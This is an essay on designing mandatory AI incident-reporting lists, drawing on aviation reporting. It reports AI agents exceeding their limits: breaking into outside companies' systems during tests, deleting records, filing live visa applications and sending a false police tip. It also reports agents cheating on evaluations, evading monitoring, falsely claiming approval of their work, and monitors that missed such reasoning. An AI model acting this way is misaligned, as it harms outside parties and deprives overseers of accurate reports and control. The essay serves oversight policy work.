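AI software can repeat a minor error thousands of times a day. If a list item covers every attempt by an agent to open a file it is not permitted to read, trivial reports could multiply much faster than they do in aviation. One remedy is to let companies report repeated minor events as a monthly total.

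Another approach is to check the items one by one, because the case against a list may apply to only one or two of them. Suppose one item produces 1,000 of the 3,000 reports but catches only one serious event that no other item covers. Without that item, the list would produce 2,000 reports and catch 94 serious events, and the threshold would fall from 80 to about 53.

The calculation leaves out the unseen work that companies must do under the general test to assess events before deciding not to report them. If they assess all 3,000 events, and each assessment takes half as much work as handling a report, the general test adds as much work as 1,500 more reports. The threshold then falls from 80 to about 37.

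Two other assumptions favour the list. The first is that staff notice every serious report among the 3,000. If they overlook more than 37% of those, and none in the smaller set of reports made under the general test, the authority would learn of a larger number of serious events from the general test. The second is that the list names nearly all the kinds of serious event that happen. If the list catches 95% of events of familiar kinds and none of unfamiliar kinds, while the general test catches 60% of both, the general test catches more once unfamiliar kinds make up over 37% of serious events. That share is probably low in airline flying, but nobody knows what it is for AI.

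### Combining the two

#### A list with a residual clause

Lawmakers can list events and then add a clause covering any other event that could have caused serious harm. People can then use the list to recognize familiar events quickly, but they also have a duty to report unfamiliar ones that meet the clause. The EU's aviation list includes catch-all items that work in a similar way.

Adding a general clause to a list makes it less certain what must be reported. A reporter who finds no matching item must still consider the clause, though in practice many probably won't. Lawyers can also argue for a narrow reading, because courts often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things similar to the items before them. A clause meant to cover unforeseen events might then exclude those least like the listed ones, unless the law states that the list does not limit the clause. Authorities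 should count reports under the clause separately, since they are not comparable with the others. If many of them describe the same kind of event, it should probably be added to the list.

#### A general test with examples

In this approach, the general test creates the duty to report, and the examples only illustrate it. The EU's 2003 aviation directive worked this way, as do the AI Act with its draft guidance and the Indonesian rule on serious incidents. Officials can usually update examples in guidance faster than lawmakers can amend a binding list. A company also can't avoid the duty just because the examples don't include its case.

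Under a general test with examples, someone still has to judge every event, including those that resemble an example, so lawmakers give up most of the speed, comparability and ease of proof that a list provides. The duty pilot at Lion Air had a general test with an apt example and still did not recognize the serious incident. This form works better for specialists with time to investigate than for a tired crew or a junior engineer.

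#### A list that creates a presumption

A law can also presume that a listed event is reportable unless the company shows that it was harmless. Under US health privacy rules, for example, a hospital must notify patients of an unauthorised disclosure of their records unless it can demonstrate a low probability that the data was compromised. Similarly, an AI developer might have to report the theft of a model's weights unless it could show that the thief obtained only an encrypted copy without the key.

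Such a presumption differs from the potential-harm conditions in European aviation, under which a captain who sees no danger need not report or explain anything. Under the presumption, a company reports when in doubt and has to give written reasons when it does not report. An authority can then inspect a sample of those reasons and penalise companies whose explanations are false or careless.

Self-interest can still affect companies' judgement, though less than under the general test, and some serious events will go unreported because of bad explanations. Suppose that companies write explanations instead of reports for 2,500 of the 3,000 listed events in the earlier example, and that five of those 2,500 are serious. The authority receives 500 reports, which include 90 serious events. That is 300 more reports and 30 more serious events than under the general test, so the threshold falls from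 80 extra reports per extra serious event to 10. But the companies have to write 2,500 explanations. If an explanation takes as long as a report, they save no time by writing one and may prefer to report the event.

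## Which AI behaviours could be listed, and what a list would miss

Whether lawmakers use only a list or combine one with a general test, someone has to write entries that an engineer can recognise. Several groups have proposed AI behaviours that companies should report before anyone is hurt, but most of these proposals are broad categories, far less detailed than aviation's list.

### Behaviours that people have proposed

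*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré et al., 2026) names three events that should prompt an international response even if nobody has confirmed any harm: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model's weights being copied out of the developer's systems, and the developer losing control of a model. The idea comes from the World Health Organization's rules, which require notification of a single case of smallpox. The paper would reserve such triggers for cases where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the behaviour and its result. For example, a developer may see its model explain how to make a toxin but not see what the user does next.

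Arnold and Llerena also want developers to report model theft and loss of control without waiting for harm. They would add information that is unexpected, that shows advanced biological or hacking abilities, or that reveals a failure of safety or security. The July 2026 version of the federal FRONTIER Act took a similar approach. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, three of its four reporting triggers required no harm.

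*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines one kind of behaviour more closely. It covers the training and testing of "super intelligence" agents, using the US government's term for advanced AI. It defines a "control incident" as one in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator has set. An action does not count as uninstructed if the operator or an attacker directed it. As Hoefer explains, an event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the developer, and the guidance has a separate category for near misses. But the guidance is voluntary, and each company has to decide what is "significant".

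The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), it asked for definitions specific enough for every company to apply in the same way, which is a good argument for a list. However, it considered voluntary channels generally better for near misses, because overly broad reporting duties could make the important reports harder to find.

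The Forum published this in May 2026, and voluntary disclosure worked unevenly over the following months. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia's government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised for the delay.

### A short illustrative list

The table below lists six items based on these ideas, using the kinds of wording in the EU's aviation list. All the wording is illustrative, and the last column shows which ideas come from a published proposal.

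| Item | Wording | Kind | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Intrusion** | An AI agent enters a computer system or account without its owner's permission | Bare fact | Adapted from OpenAI's August 2026 request to California |
| **Weights** | A copy of a frontier model's weights leaves the places its developer has authorised | Bare fact | Gomez and colleagues; Arnold and Llerena |
| **Records** | An agent deletes, alters or fabricates a record that people use to monitor it | Bare fact | Illustration |
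| **Stop order** | An agent is still acting 10 minutes after its operator ordered it to stop | Measured threshold | Illustration |
| **Uninstructed action** | An agent does something outside its task that harmed, or could have harmed, anyone other than its operator | Potential-harm condition | Adapted from NIST, NSA and CISA |
| **Anything else** | Any other unexpected behaviour that could lead to serious harm, whether or not it resembles the items above | Residual clause | Adapted from Arnold and Llerena |

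A real list would probably also need an item on help with weapons. This item is hard to write as a bare fact, because an expert has to judge how much a model's answer added to what the user could find in a textbook.

#### Intrusion

The developer can find an intrusion in its log of the agent's actions, and the system's owner can find it in login records. Hugging Face, for example, detected the July break-in itself. Disputes would mostly be about whether the agent had permission to enter. If a database has no password, a developer might argue that its owner had left it open to everyone. The word "enters" leaves out failed attempts, which keeps the number of reports down but means some near misses go unreported.

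#### Weights

Security staff would check network and access logs for a large transfer. If they missed it, they might learn of the theft only when somebody offered the copy for sale. The developer and the authority could disagree about whether a theft counts if the thief took only part of the model or cannot decrypt the copy. They could also disagree about a copy in a contractor's data centre if the developer had never listed its authorised locations.

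#### Records

This item replaces "deception", which Arnold and Llerena consider notoriously hard to define, especially if the definition depends on an agent's intentions. A reviewer can instead compare the agent's log with a second record that the agent cannot change, such as one kept by a cloud provider. Without that second record, a forged log might go unnoticed. Companies would probably dispute routine cases, such as an agent that deletes an old log to free up disk space.

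This kind of item would be useful alongside the one on intrusion. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and in 25 of them the agent both exceeded its task and used some form of deception.

#### Stop order

"Loss of control" is as vague as "deception", so this item covers an agent that keeps acting after an order to stop, which an operator can time. The control software records when the operator gave the order and when the agent last acted. If the operator was running a thousand copies of the agent and the order failed to reach one of them, people might disagree about whether that copy had ignored it. The item also misses any agent that nobody has tried to stop, which is a large gap.

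#### Uninstructed action

The people affected may notice such an action first, or staff may find it when they review the logs. Hoefer describes two cases that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. In one, a model that was supposed to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US State Department website. Officials processed none of them. In the other, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

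Neither case clearly involved an intrusion, since anyone may submit a public form. The false tip could have led officers to an innocent person, so it probably meets the condition. The visa applications are harder to classify. One company might call them harmless, while another might point out that thousands of them could have delayed real applicants.

#### Anything else

Engineers would have to recognise a behaviour as unexpected, and a developer could avoid the clause by claiming to have predicted it. Under *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), a company would write a "national security case" before deploying a frontier system, and would later have to report any event that weakened a claim in that document. An authority could then compare the event with what the company had written before deployment. But a company that made only modest claims would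 have little to report.

### Testing the list on the 2026 break-ins

After OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records. On 30 July, it disclosed three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It added a fourth in September, in an alignment assessment that examined why the models had behaved as they did. According to that assessment by Anthropic, this is what happened:

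- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model went on to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target of the exercise. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into outside accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real.
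- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January 2026, after it had been unable to abort its task.

All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet.

Google's and Meta's models were involved in similar events. Fischer and Presta report that Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it. Google told the public about this nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a test, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).

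The table compares the illustrative list with two general tests. An event meets the actual-harm test if it caused a death, an injury, serious damage to property or a serious breach of people's rights. It meets the potential-harm test if it could have caused any of these. The last two rows are the hypothetical cases of a biased hiring tool and a chatbot conversation before a suicide.

| Event | Illustrative list | Actual harm | Potential harm |
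|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5** | Yes (intrusion) | Doubtful, as no serious loss is known | Yes |
| **Claude Opus 4.7** | Yes (intrusion) | Arguable, depending on the data | Yes |
| **Anthropic's research model** | Yes (intrusion) | Probably not | Arguable, because it stopped |
| **Early Claude Opus 4.6** | Yes (intrusion) | Unclear | Probably |
| **Gemini, three companies** | Yes (intrusion) | Doubtful, as no serious loss is known | Probably |
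| **Meta's model** | Yes (intrusion) | Unclear | Probably |
| **Biased hiring tool** | Only the residual clause | Yes, once someone finds the bias | Yes, if someone looks for it |
| **Companion chatbot** | Only the residual clause | Yes, if someone links the death to the chatbot | Yes, but so might many harmless conversations |

The list covers the break-ins well, but it was written with hindsight. Drafters working before the summer of 2026 might still have included intrusion, since California's 2025 law already mentioned cyberattacks by models acting without human oversight.

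The potential-harm test covers most of the same events but depends more on the company's judgement, which can change quickly. In July, Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly referred to a simulation. By September, it had concluded that this reasoning was biased, that the models had been reckless and that the incidents were serious. A company applying the test in July would have had to rely on the milder account, even though it was clear from the start that a model had entered somebody else's system.

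### What a list of agent behaviours would miss

The biased hiring tool stays within its task of ranking applicants as its users ask. The harm appears only in the combined results of many rankings. Drafters could add a measured threshold, such as interview rates that differ between groups by more than a fixed amount, but the provider might lack the data to apply it.

A companion chatbot may also cause harm without any separate event that its operator would recognise. Gomez and colleagues call this a "standing condition", a continuing, low-level harm spread across a large population. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 people a week, or 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not mean that ChatGPT caused those symptoms. Reporting every such conversation would be impractical, because the authority would receive about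 half a million reports a week from one product.

They suggest watching for abnormal changes instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Companies would first agree on categories of harm, then monitor them continuously and report when a rate rose above a set tolerance. Companies have not yet agreed on these categories. OpenAI measures risk factors for mental illness, while Anthropic measures "disempowerment potential", so their figures cannot be added together.

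The same paper provides some evidence of how much a short list of behaviours would miss. Gomez and colleagues applied their framework, which includes the three named triggers, to ten documented cases. They classed five as needing an international response, but only one of these, a state-sponsored hacking campaign that used Claude, qualified through a named trigger. The other four, including one involving large numbers of sexualised deepfakes made with Grok, qualified only when the researchers grouped many smaller harms and assessed them together.

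Ten cases are too few to give a reliable proportion, and the researchers were testing their own framework. Some results also depended heavily on judgement. The framework normally required level 4 on a five-level severity scale, but the deepfakes and the psychological harm from chatbots did not exceed level 3 in any category. The cases still suggest that a list of behaviours needs a separate way to detect harm that builds up slowly.

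A list, however it is worded, also has no effect on companies that have no duty to report. Matias and Zhang note that people had deployed or downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools by early 2026, and that half of the downloaded agents were designed to work in unconstrained environments. If only frontier developers had to report intrusions, a break-in by one of these tools could go unreported if a small firm ran the tool and the developer of the underlying model did not notice.

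### How many reports there would be

The list does not include cheating, although agents often cheat, for example by copying an answer or altering a test instead of doing the work. "Any cheating on a task" would be a short item with no harm condition, like "any rejected take-off", but it could produce too many reports to manage.

Test results suggest how large the number of reports could be. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models in the institute's hacking tests tried to cheat, and GPT-5.4 had a cheating rate of 14.1%. If the same share of ordinary runs involved cheating, a million runs would produce 141,000 reports. At van Es's estimate of one rejected take-off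 in 1,800, a million airline take-offs would produce about 560.

The real number could be very different, because hacking tests do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines something closer to ordinary use: 8,600 real sessions in which agents wrote software. About 2% of the sessions involved a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% involved a severe case of misrepresenting success. For example, some agents falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. If the rate held elsewhere, a million sessions would include about 20,000 severe cases of each behaviour. The illustrative item on records would cover some of these cases, so that item might need its own limit.

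#### Thresholds and periodic totals

A list could limit individual reports to cases where the behaviour affected someone outside the company or got past a control meant to stop it. The company would count the remaining cases and send the authority one monthly report for each model, with the total and a random sample of logs to check, instead of twenty thousand separate reports. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies combine and anonymise some of them.

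A second threshold, based on the idea of a tolerance, could apply to the totals. Suppose a company runs a million tasks a month and 2% of them, or 20,000, involve a listed behaviour. If the tasks were independent, chance would usually move that total by no more than about 300 either way, so a rise to 22,000 would almost certainly reflect a real change. But one customer may run nearly the same task thousands of times, and those tasks would not be independent, so the authority would have to allow a wider margin.

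Totals work poorly for rare, serious events because one break-in would be lost among thousands of minor cases. Every intrusion or theft of model weights should therefore require its own report.

Regulators would also have to decide what counts as one event, which Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem. Anthropic's four incidents involved seven runs, because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four of the runs. Gemini's break-ins could count as one event or three. The EU's rules on digital failures in finance require firms to group related incidents that have the same root cause. An AI law could similarly require one report per cause, stating the number of runs and victims.

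### Where the comparison with aviation weakens

AI developers have few terms as standard as "rejected take-off", which means the same thing to pilots everywhere. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* identifies manipulation, psychological harm and loss of control as the areas where definitions are weakest. Terms based on a particular technology also go out of date. Sidhu and colleagues point out that categories drawn up before the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

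Aviation incidents also have more witnesses. Several people may have to report the same collision on the ground, so their reports can be checked against each other. Only the developer can see the early signs of most AI incidents, and Gomez and colleagues note that it has the least incentive to report them. Intrusions are a partial exception, since the owner of the affected system may notice them.

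Aircraft also have certified designs and approved manuals, so an engineer can tell when an aircraft departs from them. An AI agent has no comparable standard, and its operator may not have set clear limits. None of the instructions in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. The illustrative item on intrusion therefore depends on permission from the system's owner, not from the AI's operator.

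Finally, AI companies replace their models within months, whereas aircraft change slowly enough that Boeing could compare stick-shaker warnings over 17 years. When Anthropic recreated the Claude Mythos 5 incident in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was unsure how well the simulation predicted real behaviour. If the difference holds outside the simulation, last year's totals could be a poor guide to this year's risk, and monthly totals would be of little use unless incidents were counted separately for each model.

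### What AI companies can do that airlines cannot

AI companies can keep a nearly complete record of what an agent did, including its written reasoning, and can later search it for events that nobody noticed at the time. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

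Investigators can also replay an AI event, which they cannot do with a flight. Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points within the incident and changed the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Such replays help an authority judge how close an event came to something worse.

Automatic detection could also reduce the work of reporting. Software could fill in a form whenever an agent entered an unfamiliar system, and a person could check the form. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting agents themselves report incidents that they cause or observe, with filters to remove large numbers of spurious reports.

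However, the records are useful only if someone searches them well. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the group that contained the fourth incident. A newer monitor, designed to detect recklessness in a model's reasoning, would have missed the Claude Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's claim that everything was simulated as true. People also notice incidents that automatic monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

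An AI law would therefore have to deal with companies that do not search their logs for incidents. Aviation's reporting deadline starts when people become aware of an event, which for an AI company could be months after it happens. Anthropic found its January incident in August. The company also took about two months to detect the false police tip from July, and told the police in early October. Under such a deadline, a company that never searches its logs never has to report. Lawmakers could require searches at fixed intervals and ask companies to include the dates of the event and its discovery in each report.

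### Whether events inside tests count

All of the break-ins in the table happened during tests, so a list that excluded tests would have missed every one. One reason to exclude some tests is that developers provoke bad behaviour to learn about it, and might test less if they had to report each result. But if an agent deletes an outside company's records during a test, the company is harmed just as much as it would be outside a test.

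The choice between individual reports and a monthly total could depend on whether the effects stayed inside the test. If a model attacks a simulated company on a closed network, the developer would include the attack in the monthly total. If it attacks a real company, the developer would report it individually. An attack on a simulated company that the model believed was real would also go in the monthly total, although the model's behaviour might be just as worrying as in a real attack.

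The item should depend on whether the agent had the system owner's permission, not on whether it escaped from its test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so no escape was involved. An item based on the owner's permission would apply if the model had entered someone's system without permission, however it got online.

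The law must also specify who reports. An outside lab was testing Gemini, a partner had built Anthropic's exercises, and a government institute ran the test in which internet access was deliberate. If only the developer has to report, it may not learn of the event in time to do so. Requiring both the developer and the tester to report would cause some duplication, as it does in aviation, but an event could then still be reported if one of them failed to report it.

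### Who should keep the list up to date

A legislature has the clearest authority to impose a duty, and companies cannot easily ignore its laws. But it is slow, and open to pressure each time it reopens a law. California's legislature narrowed its list in two months, but had not widened it by December 2026.

A regulator can change a list without a new statute, and Arnold and Llerena recommend giving regulators narrow powers to do so. This makes quick updates possible but does not guarantee them, as the European Commission's delay over drones showed. It would help to set a fixed date for an annual review, and to let the regulator add an item immediately for a limited time, such as a year, while it consults companies and the public.

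A technical body knows the most about the wording. NIST, the US standards agency, published its guidance on control incidents with the two security agencies about three months after the break-in, but it does not always work that fast. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people attended a workshop on managing AI incidents on 14 May, and NIST announced its report in November. More importantly, its guidance is voluntary, so a company that disagrees with a definition can ignore it.

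The legislature could set the duty to report, the protection for people who report and the residual clause. The regulator could then adopt the list, with the technical body drafting and testing the items. EU aviation law already puts the duty in one regulation and the list in another, which the Commission can amend.

Testing a proposed item would be easier than in aviation because AI companies have so many logs. Before the regulator adopted an item, a few companies could search last month's logs for matching events. If the item on records produced 40,000 cases rather than 40, the drafters would know it needed a threshold. Companies could also search older logs for a newly listed behaviour, so the regulator would not have to wait years for its first figures.

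Some items should eventually come off the list. Arnold and Llerena expect certain events to become less important to report once people understand them well. But each change to the list makes it harder to compare one year with the next. To make comparison easier, a regulator could retire an item and give its replacement a new number instead of quietly changing the wording. It could also ask companies to count events under both versions for a few months.
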